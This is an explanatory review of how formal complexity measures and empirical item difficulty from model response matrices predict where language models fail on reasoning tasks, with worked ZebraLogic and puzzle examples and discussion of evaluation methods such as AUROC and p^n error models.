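# Formal Complexity and Item Response Difficulty as Predictors of Reasoning Failure in Language Models

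## The two measures and what it means to predict failure

Researchers test how often language models reason correctly by using benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark score is an average, so it doesn't show which questions a model will get wrong. To predict where a model will fail, or to build a harder test for the next model, researchers have to rate the difficulty of each question. The two main ways to do this are to count something in the problem, such as the steps in a proof or the number of unknowns, and to give the question to many models and record which of them answer it correctly.

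A small puzzle from the 1,000 in *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both measures. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in separate houses in a row of three. Each has a different drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). Arnold is not in house 1, and neither is the photographer. Eric drinks milk and Arnold drinks water. The cook lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker, who is not in house 2.

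Someone lives to the left of the milk drinker, which rules out house 1, so milk and Eric go in house 3 and cooking goes in house 2. The photographer must then be in house 3, which leaves gardening for house 1. Arnold and water go in house 2, and Peter and tea go in house 1. The solver can fill all nine cells without having to guess and backtrack. The puzzle is also small. Three names fit into three houses in 3! = 6 ways, and so do the drinks and the hobbies, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 candidate grids. The largest puzzles in the set, with six houses and six attributes, have about 10^17.

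The other grade comes from models' results. Lin and colleagues grouped their puzzles by number of candidate grids, and this one is in the lowest group, with fewer than 1,000. DeepSeek-R1 solved 98.4 percent of the puzzles in that group, GPT-4o 80.0 percent and the much smaller Phi-3.5-4B 19.4 percent. In the top group, with 10^10 or more candidate grids, the same models solved 28.5, 0.5 and 0 percent. To grade this puzzle alone, one would list the models that filled in all nine cells correctly.

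Those models date from early 2025 and before, but small models still show the same decline. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, gave the puzzles to two versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. The version tuned to follow instructions solved 97.8 percent of the lowest group and 6 percent of the highest. The "thinking" version, which writes out long chains of reasoning first, solved 79.1 percent of the lowest group and none of the highest. Both were limited to 4,096 tokens (word pieces) of output, which probably cut the thinking version off before it reached an answer. A puzzle with 216 possible grids, or 10^17, has that many whichever version attempts it, but a difficulty grade based on which models solved it would have changed with the version and the token limit.

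An item is one question or problem in a test, scored right or wrong. A response matrix records which model got which item right. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) defines it as a grid of ones and zeros, with a row per model and a column per question. The matrix in *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, has 35 rows and 2,000 columns. Formal complexity is any quantity that one can compute from the problem itself without running a language model on it. Empirical difficulty is an estimate from the response matrix. The crudest estimate is the share of models that fail the item. More often, the estimate comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate item difficulty and test-taker ability together.

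A third measure of difficulty comes from people. In *ZebraLogic* (2024), the Hugging Face post that announced the benchmark, one of its makers reports needing about a minute and a half for a three-by-three puzzle and 10 to 15 minutes for a four-by-four. Solving time grows seven- to tenfold between those sizes, while the number of candidate grids grows about 1,500-fold. Human-rated difficulty, a person's or a curriculum's judgement of how hard an item is, is a poor substitute for either of the other measures, though it is readily available because many test questions come with a school level or competition round. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' miss rates on the New York Times Spelling Bee with the difficulty for human players, using 10,000 solvers per puzzle. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings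 match and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 depending on the model.

A language model also can't replace the human judges. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of exam question difficulty agreed more with one another than with the difficulty students actually had, and were generally too low. So a finding that models fail more on problems people call hard is evidence about people's labels, and doesn't show how well proof depth or a response matrix would have predicted those failures.

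### Where difficulty comes from

Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, sorted the many existing definitions of difficulty by whether they are based on the problem (its statement or its solution), the search that leads from statement to solution, or a population of solvers. Formal complexity covers definitions based on the problem or the search, since neither requires a test-taker. Empirical difficulty covers those based on a population of solvers.

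Every three-by-three puzzle has exactly 216 possible grids, however helpful its clues. To measure the search itself, Lin and colleagues ran Z3, a conventional logic solver, on each puzzle and counted how often it reached a contradiction and had to backtrack. This count is still a measure of formal complexity, because Z3 is not a language model.

Hernández-Orallo uses "complexity" for the problem and "difficulty" for the route from statement to solution, and the two can differ completely. For example, an environment might emit a random string of bits and give a reward for each bit repeated back. No short description of the correct sequence of actions exists, so the solution is as complex as it could be by that standard, but earning the reward only requires the trivial behaviour of copying the input. Measures of search have a different weakness, as they depend heavily on how one chooses to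 represent the problem and its solutions.

Formal complexity is therefore a family of measures, and some can predict difficulty much better than others. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 grid puzzles of 20 kinds, including sudoku. How well a puzzle's solution compresses accounted for 38.5 percent of the variation in difficulty, after adjustment for the number of predictors. The number of moves accounted for 9.2 percent. Testing move count alone would have made formal complexity look like a much weaker predictor.

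Researchers who estimate difficulty from a population of solvers don't have to make this choice. But as Hernández-Orallo points out, the procedure doesn't assess what makes an item hard. The difficulty value it produces depends on the population of solvers.

### How to score a prediction

Suppose five puzzles need 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20 deductions, and that 10, 30, 20, 60 and 90 percent of models fail them. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, replaces each value with its rank, so the deductions become 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the failure rates become 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a puzzle's two ranks and n is the number of puzzles. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Because ρ depends only on the ranks, it would still be 0.9 if the last puzzle needed 2,000 deductions.

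Rank correlation compares two gradings of items. To judge forecasts of individual right and wrong answers, researchers mostly use AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose a model solves two items, to which the predictor gave probabilities of success of 0.9 and 0.6, and fails three, to which it gave 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as half, and random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

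AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on whether the probabilities are right. Halving every score in the example leaves it at 0.83. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed success rates. If a predictor assigns 0.8 to ten items and the model solves six, the gap is 0.2. If it assigns 0.3 to ten others and the model solves three, there is no gap. The average gap, weighted by the number of items, is the expected calibration error, which here is 0.1. Good calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. A predictor that assigned 0.45 to all twenty items, of which the model solved nine, would have no calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5.

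Careful studies therefore report both figures. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports them for a predictor that uses ratings of what each item demands. On items like those in its training data, the predictor's best result was an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, with nearly perfect calibration.

A predictor can also have a high AUROC without using any information about the items. Suppose a strong model solves nine items out of ten and a weak model solves one out of ten. A predictor that assigns 0.9 to every answer from the strong model and 0.1 to every answer from the weak model has an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty answers. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026) avoids this problem by computing AUROC in two directions, across models for one question and across questions for one model. The second direction is the relevant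 one for predicting where a given model fails, and there this predictor's AUROC is exactly 0.5 because it gives all of a model's questions the same score.

### How the comparison gets rigged

It is very easy to make empirical difficulty look like the better predictor. In its simplest form, it is the share of models that fail an item. Its correlation with the failure rate in the same response matrix is 1, because the two are the same list of numbers, so any formal measure will do worse. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers of scientific papers, calls this kind of error circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data first to define a variable and then to test it.

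The leak also occurs when the target is a single model, though it is less obvious. In the invented matrix below, 1 marks a correct answer.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved by, of A to D | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
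| Solved by, of A to C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose we predict which items model D fails by treating items that more models solved as easier. D solved items 1 and 4 and failed the other four, which makes eight pairs of a solved item and a failed one. A pair scores one point if the solved item ranks as easier and half a point if the two tie. With the counts from all four models, item 1 ranks as easier than every item D failed, while item 4 ranks as easier than items 5 and 6 and ties with items 2 and 3. That is 7 points out of 8, an AUROC of 0.875. Without D's own answers, item 1 ties with items 2 and 3 and ranks as easier than items 5 and 6, while item 4 loses twice and ties twice. The total falls to 4 out of 8, an AUROC of 0.5. The answers from models A, B and C therefore predicted D's failures no better than chance, and the apparent success came entirely from including D's own answers.

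The effect is large with only four models. In a matrix of 35 models, such as the one in *RIDE*, one model's answer moves an item's share of correct answers by less than three percentage points. This reduces the leak, though near-copies of the target model among the other 34 would restore some of it. The remedy is to estimate difficulty without the models whose failures are to be predicted. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates difficulty from the answers of many models and then checks the estimates against the performance of several large ones. This check is most informative when the models used for it contributed nothing to the estimates.

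Hernández-Orallo describes another circularity, in how difficulty is estimated. Estimating an item's difficulty requires test-takers of known ability, but their ability is known only from earlier tests. Psychometricians, who measure human abilities, gradually overcame this by starting with informal assessments and refining their estimates of both ability and difficulty with each round of testing. This circularity affects how good the estimates are, but it does not give empirical difficulty an advantage over formal complexity.

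Double dipping can also make formal complexity look like a better predictor than it is. A researcher who computes a dozen counts for every puzzle, keeps the one that best matches the failures and then reports the match on those same puzzles has used the same failures to choose the measure and to test it.

### Four prediction cases

The held-out data can be a row of the response matrix, a column, or both, and each is a different forecasting problem. *A two-step learning approach for solving full and almost full cold start problems* (Pahikkala, Stock and colleagues, 2014) sets out the general scheme for predictions about pairs, such as a drug and its target. In the most studied setting, both members of the pair appear elsewhere in the data and only their combination is missing, which for a benchmark means filling in a blank cell. A forecast is usually needed because the model or the item is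 new, which gives the cases below.

| Case | Formal complexity before testing | Empirical difficulty before testing |
|---|---|---|
| Known item, new model | Available if the item has a structure to count | Available from earlier models' answers |
| New item, known model | Available on the same condition | Not available; others have to estimate it from the item's content |
| New item, new model | Available on the same condition | Not available, and the model's ability is unknown as well |
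| New kind of task | Available only if someone defines a count for the new task | Not available |

A developer who runs a newly released model on an old benchmark has known items and a new model. Empirical difficulty has the advantage here because dozens of earlier models have already tried the items. But it gives each item a single difficulty for all models, and *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that models can differ systematically in which items favour them. It also can't rank the items that every earlier model failed, and a stronger model's successes and failures may fall on exactly those items. A formal count can still rank them. Neither measure can show how hard an item the new model can solve until the model has answered a few.

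When the model is known but the item is new, the item has no empirical difficulty because nobody has answered it, but its formal complexity can be computed quickly. The model's results on earlier items of similar complexity then provide a forecast. GPT-4o solved 2.5 percent of the ZebraLogic puzzles with between 10^6 and 10^10 candidate grids, so the predicted success rate for a new puzzle in that range, such as one with four houses and five attributes, is 2.5 percent. The alternative is to estimate the new item's difficulty from its text, based on what hard items looked like in the past. Shang and colleagues did this with numerical summaries of each question's wording. Within one type of task, the method worked well in both directions, as measured by AUROC. However, it only estimates empirical difficulty, so it adds its own error to any error that measured difficulty would have had in predicting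 failure.

When the item and the model are both new, the matrix has no row or column for either. Pahikkala and colleagues call this the full cold start and point out that prediction must then rely on features of the objects themselves. These could be the item's formal complexity or wording, and the model's size or scores on other tests.

Predicting failure on a new kind of task is harder still, even for a familiar model. Formal counts have no common scale across tasks, so a model's record on proofs of depth six doesn't directly show how it will do on four-by-five grids. Learned estimates of difficulty also transfer poorly. When Shang and colleagues trained their predictor on one type of task and tested it on another, its AUROC across questions for a given model fell most of the way to 0.5. That figure is the 90th percentile over models, so for most models the predictor ranked questions even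 less accurately. Its ranking of models on a given question held up better, though unevenly, probably because a model that is strong on one task tends to be strong on others.

Because the cases differ this much, an accuracy figure for a predictor means little unless readers know what was new to the predictor. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tests these cases separately. One experiment tests a predictor of correct answers on models absent from its training data. Another trains the predictor on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and tests it on the trivia questions of TriviaQA.

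## What formal complexity counts, and the theory that links it to error

The three-house puzzle about Eric, Peter and Arnold is small enough that one can work out all the main formal measures by hand. The simplest is the number of variables and constraints. Lin and colleagues use one variable per attribute per house, which makes nine variables with three possible values each. There are also nine constraints: the six clues, and three rules that no name, drink or hobby appears twice.

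The size of a puzzle's search space, meaning the number of candidate solutions, depends on how the puzzle is represented. The figure of 216 assumes that the solver never tries a grid with a repeated value. Without this rule built in, the solver has 3^9 = 19,683 possible grids. Many solvers work only with true-or-false statements, such as "Eric lives in house 3". The puzzle has 27 of these, which gives 2^27, or about 134 million, combinations.

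Proof length is the number of deductions that lead from the clues to the answer. Proof depth is the number of deductions in the longest chain where each deduction depends on the previous one.

| Step | Deduction | Follows from | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Milk is not in house 1 | The cook lives to its left | 1 |
| 2 | Milk is in house 3 | Step 1; milk is not in house 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Eric is in house 3 | Step 2; Eric drinks milk | 3 |
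| 4 | Cooking is in house 2 | Step 2; the cook is next to milk | 3 |
| 5 | Photography is in house 3 | Step 4; photography is not in house 1 | 4 |
| 6 | Gardening is in house 1 | Step 4; photography is not in house 1 | 4 |
| 7 | Arnold is in house 2 | Step 3; Arnold is not in house 1 | 4 |
| 8 | Peter is in house 1 | Step 3; Arnold is not in house 1 | 4 |
| 9 | Water is in house 2 | Step 7; Arnold drinks water | 5 |
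| 10 | Tea is in house 1 | Steps 2 and 9 | 6 |

This proof has length 10 and depth 6. We can add one deduction at the start: water is not in house 1, because Arnold isn't. Milk isn't there either, so tea must be, and water then goes in house 2 before we place Arnold. The new proof has length 11 and depth 4. A puzzle usually has many proofs, so its "depth" means little unless we specify which proof or take the minimum over all of them.

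The last measure is the number of contradictions the solver encounters, called conflicts. This puzzle produces none. In harder puzzles the count depends partly on which guesses the solver makes, so Lin and colleagues averaged it over 32 runs of Z3 per puzzle.

### Volume and search hardness

These measures can rank two problems in opposite orders, as two invented puzzles about light switches illustrate. The "chain" has twenty switches. The first is on, and whenever a switch is on, so is the next. The "knot" has only three switches, A, B and C, and four clues: at least one of A and B is on; A is on or B is off; A and B are not both on; and at least one of B and C is on.

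The only solution to the knot is A on, B off, C on, but no single clue fixes any switch. Suppose a solver guesses that A is off. The first clue then requires B to be on and the second requires it to be off, so the solver has to backtrack. If it guesses that A is on, the clues settle B and C. A solver that starts with A and is equally likely to guess on or off will therefore meet 0.5 conflicts on average. It can avoid guessing by combining the first two clues, which show that A must be on whether B is on or off. The proof then takes three steps.

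| | House puzzle | Chain | Knot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 9 | 20 | 3 |
| Constraints | 9 | 20 | 4 |
| Candidate solutions | 216 | 1,048,576 | 8 |
| Proof length | 10 | 19 | 3 |
| Proof depth | 6 | 19 | 3 |
| Average conflicts | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The chain is harder than the knot by every measure except conflicts. The chain has a lot of volume, which is the amount of work an item requires when every part of the work is easy. The knot has some search hardness, which is how much trial and backtracking a solver needs. A knot with three switches is easy, but in larger knots a solver can take many steps to discover a wrong guess and may make several more guesses in the meantime.

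The same gap appears in real test sets. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) introduces a variant of ZebraLogic with search spaces about as large as the original's but substantially higher Z3 conflict counts at every level. The two sets would seem equally hard if graded by the number of candidate grids.

Proof complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how large proofs have to be, offers further measures. Much of it concerns resolution, a proof system that merges two clauses into a new one, as in the first step of the knot. *From Small Space to Small Width in Resolution* (2014) defines a proof's length as its number of clauses, its width as the size of its largest clause, and its space as the largest number of earlier clauses that the prover must keep for later use. *Supercritical Space-Width Trade-offs for Resolution* (2016)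 describes families of formulas that have short proofs made of small clauses but still require a lot of space. An item could therefore be hard because there is so much to keep track of, even if it needs only a few simple steps.

### Hard classes and single items

Lin and colleagues point out that their kind of puzzle is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that solves every large puzzle in a reasonable time, and such a method would also solve a huge range of other problems. NP-completeness describes the worst puzzles of each size and how the work grows as the size increases. The house puzzle can still take only ten deductions, and many large puzzles can be easy because their clues are direct. NP-completeness also can't be used to grade items within ZebraLogic, since they all belong to the same class.

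Worst-case complexity places no limit on any single item, because a program that has stored the answer only needs to print it. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) discusses the case of a lookup table, which reduces computation to a minimum if there is enough memory. A model trained on a published puzzle and its solution may have something close to such a table for that puzzle.

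### Success as a product of steps

These measures can predict error only with a theory that connects them to it. In the simplest theory, a solution has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. The probability of success is then p^n. For a 100-step solution, this is about 0.37 when p = 0.99 and about 0.90 when p = 0.999.

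If a model completes each step correctly and independently with probability p, its chance of solving an n-step problem falls to one half when p^n = 0.5, or n = ln 0.5 / ln p. This length is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. For small error rates it is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows problems about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that short tests understate progress, since an improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent looks tiny on one-step questions.

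The formula p^n does not strictly require the steps to be independent. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) writes the probability of success as the product of each step's probability of being right given that all earlier steps were right, which is true by definition. This product equals p^n whenever each of those probabilities is p. The formula therefore assumes that the steps are equally hard and that a long, correct history makes the next step neither easier nor harder.

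Assuming that all steps are equally hard is a strong assumption when comparing different items. Fifty steps that each succeed with probability 0.999 all succeed with probability 0.95, while ten steps at 0.9 all succeed with probability 0.35, so counting steps would rank these two items in the wrong order. The choice of what counts as a step is also somewhat arbitrary. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that its version of the formula applies to a chosen decomposition of the problem. Describing 100 steps at 0.99 as 50 double steps at 0.98 doesn't change the forecast, but if one item is counted in single steps and another in double steps, their step counts are not comparable.

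### Complexity as the shortest solution

In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to remove this arbitrariness by defining the complexity of a question, κ, as the smallest number of elementary steps in any valid solution. An elementary step is one move of a fixed Turing machine (a simple abstract computer). They then propose two laws for an optimal reasoning model. The number of reasoning tokens it writes should be proportional to κ, and its accuracy should be e^(−λκ), where λ depends on the model. The accuracy law is p^n again, with n = κ and λ = −ln p.

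κ is generally intractable to compute. Even getting near the minimum can be infeasible, because *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (2019) proves that it is NP-hard to find a resolution proof at most polynomially longer than the shortest one. Measuring a solver's proof doesn't solve the problem, because typical solvers produce proofs that are far from optimal, as *Understanding Space in Proof Complexity* (2010) notes.

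Zhang and colleagues therefore test two consequences of the laws that don't require κ. The first, monotonicity, is that the model should write more tokens and be less accurate on a more complex question than on a simpler one. The second, compositionality, is that when a prompt contains two unrelated questions, their token counts should add up and their accuracies should multiply, so that accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 become 0.56 for getting both right. They prove that, under certain conditions, the two properties together imply the laws. The main idea is that m unrelated questions of equal complexity have m times the complexity of one, so if they also take m times the tokens, tokens must be proportional to complexity.

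To test monotonicity, they wrote 40 seed questions in mathematics, science, language and code, and made 30 versions of each. Version 12 of a question applies the same operation 12 times, for example 12 moves through a maze of letters. They ran ten open models, averaged the results over the 40 questions at each number of repetitions, and computed rank correlations. The number of repetitions had a correlation between 0.875 and 0.995 with tokens written, and between −0.87 and −0.98 with the logarithm of accuracy. Within single subjects, the accuracy correlation was sometimes much weaker, for example only −0.40 for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in mathematics.

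Compositionality mostly failed when ten models were tested on 250 pairs of mathematics problems, each joining two problems from different subjects. Under compositionality, the token count and log accuracy for a pair should each equal the sum of the values for its two problems. Across the models, the total deviation from these sums was 32 to 53 percent of the expected total for token counts and 69 to 237 percent for log accuracy. In one case, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote about 2,200 tokens for a question on cookies and 3,500 for one on polynomials, and answered both correctly in all eight attempts. Given both together, it wrote about 730 tokens and succeeded in only a quarter of its attempts.

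Some of this seems to be habit rather than inability. Fine-tuning on correct solutions whose lengths added up properly raised the smallest model's average score on six benchmarks from 47.6 to 52.4 percent. Fine-tuning on correct solutions chosen at random raised it only to 49.3 percent.

The evidence for the laws is limited. The monotonicity test uses only ranks, so a model whose accuracy fell linearly would do just as well as one whose accuracy fell exponentially. Averaging over 40 questions also hides how unpredictable single questions are. The compositionality test does check the exponential shape, and the models depart from it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a shortcoming of the models, which is consistent because the laws describe an optimal model, but it means the accuracy law can't yet be used to forecast an actual model's accuracy.

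κ can also understate a puzzle's difficulty. The shortest solution may begin with a lucky guess, so κ can leave out the work of finding that solution. κ measures volume, and the repeated operations in the monotonicity test vary only volume.

### What transformers can compute

Another body of theory concerns which problems a model could solve at all. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. With realistic numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input gets longer and whose number of components grows only polynomially. An idealised transformer that can first write a polynomial number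 of intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Researchers believe this class is much larger, but the question was still open in August 2026.

A transformer's layers limit how many operations it can perform one after another. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that this number has a fixed ceiling without written steps, and that T written steps raise it to T. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) adds that transformers gain little power if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and that many sequential problems appear to need linear growth.

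For some problems, researchers have proved lower bounds on how many steps a model must write. One such problem is finding the parity of a string of bits, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. A model can write the running parity after each bit, so for 1011 it would write odd, odd, even, odd. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the string's length in a simplified transformer, where each attention head can look at only one position at a time. The same transformer can tell whether all the bits are ones without writing any steps, because it only has to look for a zero. Two questions about the same 500 bits can therefore need very different amounts of writing, and input length doesn't capture that difference.

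These theorems describe how requirements grow with input length in the worst case, so they don't imply that a given model will fail a given item. For example, there are only about a million strings of 20 bits, and a large enough transformer could store the parity of each. The positive results don't guarantee success either, because training may never find a solution that a transformer can express. Parity is in TC⁰, and some theoretical transformers can compute it without written steps, but Amiri and colleagues note that trained transformers consistently struggle with it on long strings.

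The theorems are more useful as a guide to what to count. For a model that answers immediately, depth should matter more than length, because a layer can carry out many separate operations at once. For a model that writes out its reasoning, the useful measure is the number of sequential steps relative to the number of tokens it is allowed. But models can fail well before they reach the theoretical limits. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably look up and add more than six numbers when they had to answer directly. A transformer could in theory do this addition in parallel, so the failure does not follow from any theorem.

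### How real errors depart from the formula

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total, so the difficulty was almost entirely volume. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A constant p would have to be about 0.955 or lower to produce this result, which doesn't fit near-perfect accuracy at the start. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

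To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. Models made more mistakes at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and this was true of larger models too, so the steps are not independent. This effect can't explain why flawless runs become rare, because a run with an error in its history is no longer flawless. But accuracy was also lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 when the history was fully correct, which is relevant to flawless runs, though this drop had nearly disappeared in the largest models. Earlier errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer.

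If the error rate rises with each step, the success rate falls faster than p^n. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate as rising linearly, by about 0.001 per step. If it starts at zero, the success rate is 0.49 at 37 steps and 0.06 at 74. With a constant error rate, doubling the length would have squared the success rate, giving 0.24 at 74 steps.

Other work gives length a smaller role. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) argue that only 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context, and that errors concentrate at a few decision points. Success would then depend on the number of these points, which may hardly grow as the text gets longer. Length also matters less when each step is very easy. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of sixteen open-weight models stayed at or near perfect accuracy on chains of up to 64 steps, so length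 alone was a poor guide to where they would fail.

The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. If a model makes an error on 1 percent of steps but corrects 90 percent of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1 percent, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.90. A model can also check its finished answer and start again if the answer is wrong. With a perfect check and a 0.37 chance of success per attempt, a model allowed three attempts succeeds about 75 percent of the time. Both gains depend on how well the model checks its work. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 31.7 percent of the ZebraLogic puzzles in one attempt. When it made 128 attempts at each puzzle, at least one was correct for 69.1 percent of the puzzles, but when it was asked to check its own answers, it solved 33.0 percent.

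Finally, a mixture of items can hide the pattern. Suppose that half the items in a test have steps with p = 0.99 and half have steps with p = 0.9. Average success is 0.63 at ten steps and 0.47 at twenty, so 37 percent of attempts fail in the first ten steps but only 25 percent of the remaining attempts fail in the next ten. The failure rate falls, although no item's error rate has changed, because the remaining attempts are mostly on the easier items.

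This has already caused a problem in a closely related debate about tasks whose length is measured by how long they take a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time, the continuous form of p^n. Ord later concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curves used to reach this conclusion don't support it, because a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising failure rates can produce the same curves.

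Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If the error rate is constant, two runs of ten steps are as likely to both succeed as one run of twenty steps is to succeed. In the mixture above, both probabilities are 0.47. If errors become more frequent as a task goes on, the two short runs are more likely to succeed than the long one. Zhao applied this test to data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the results for five frontier models suggested that failure rates rise within a task. In a later release of the data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The same pattern could arise because human time is only a loose measure of difficulty, and to rule this out researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths.

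## Experiments that make generated problems longer and deeper

If formal complexity predicts failure anywhere, it should do so on puzzles, where an experimenter can easily vary the length of a task while keeping its rules fixed. A short program can generate a puzzle of any size and check any proposed solution, so the experimenter can raise one setting and plot the share of correct answers against it.

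A model is also less likely to have already seen the answer to a generated problem. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noticed in *The Illusion of Thinking* that people did better on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, while models did worse. One possible reason is that more of the 2024 problems had leaked into the models' training data. Some generators make such leaks almost impossible. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues ask models about randomly generated grammars, and they prove that 10 symbols of each of two kinds allow at least 2^1080 different grammars. Classic puzzles offer much less protection. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks has only one shortest solution, and many websites explain it.

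### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour, and they can't move backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack at each step.

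| Puzzle | Setting | Length of shortest solution | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | n disks | 2^n − 1 | 8 disks, 255 moves |
| Checker Jumping | n checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each, 24 moves |
| River Crossing | n pairs | Roughly proportional to n | 3 pairs, 11 crossings |
| Blocks World | n blocks | Roughly proportional to n | 4 blocks, 7 moves |

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models that write out long reasoning with closely related models that don't: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also ran o3-mini at two effort settings and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output. Each model made 25 attempts per level, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator replayed the moves, and any illegal move made the attempt a failure.

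The results fell into three regimes. On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking matched or beat the thinking models while using fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the thinking models did better. On the largest puzzles, both kinds scored zero, even when the models without thinking got enough extra attempts to use as many tokens as the thinking models. Zero out of 25 is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, since a model with a true success rate of 10 percent would score zero about 7 percent of the time.

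Thinking models wrote more reasoning as puzzles grew until accuracy approached zero, then wrote less, although most runs were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* instead requires an optimal model's reasoning to lengthen in proportion to complexity. Because of the drop, a short chain of reasoning can indicate either a very easy item or one the model has almost no chance of solving.

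On Tower of Hanoi puzzles with one to four disks, Claude often found a correct solution early in its reasoning and then went on to explore wrong ones. With five to seven disks, correct solutions became somewhat more common as the reasoning went on. With eight or more, almost no correct solutions appeared at any point.

The number of moves predicted failure well within each puzzle but hardly at all across puzzles. Claude with thinking solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, and with ten disks it often made about 100 correct moves before its first error. Yet it failed the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, making its first error around the fourth. The number of candidate solutions doesn't explain this either. Shojaee and colleagues point out that there are vastly fewer possible sequences of 11 crossings than of 255 disk moves.

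Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web, so models had little practice with them, but they did not test this. Tower of Hanoi also differs in that a solver who knows the standard method never has to choose between moves, whereas every trip in River Crossing involves choosing passengers and checking who remains on each bank. In either case, the number of moves does not measure what made River Crossing hard, so they recommend comparing complexity only within a puzzle.

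### How sudden is the collapse?

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which makes failure on Tower of Hanoi look more sudden than it is. Suppose a model makes errors at a constant rate and has a 50 percent chance of completing 100 moves without a mistake. By the p^n formula, it would solve 81 percent of puzzles with five disks, 41 percent with seven, 17 percent with eight and 3 percent with nine. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent with eight disks and almost none with nine. A constant error rate can therefore account for the "collapse", at least on this part of the model's curve.

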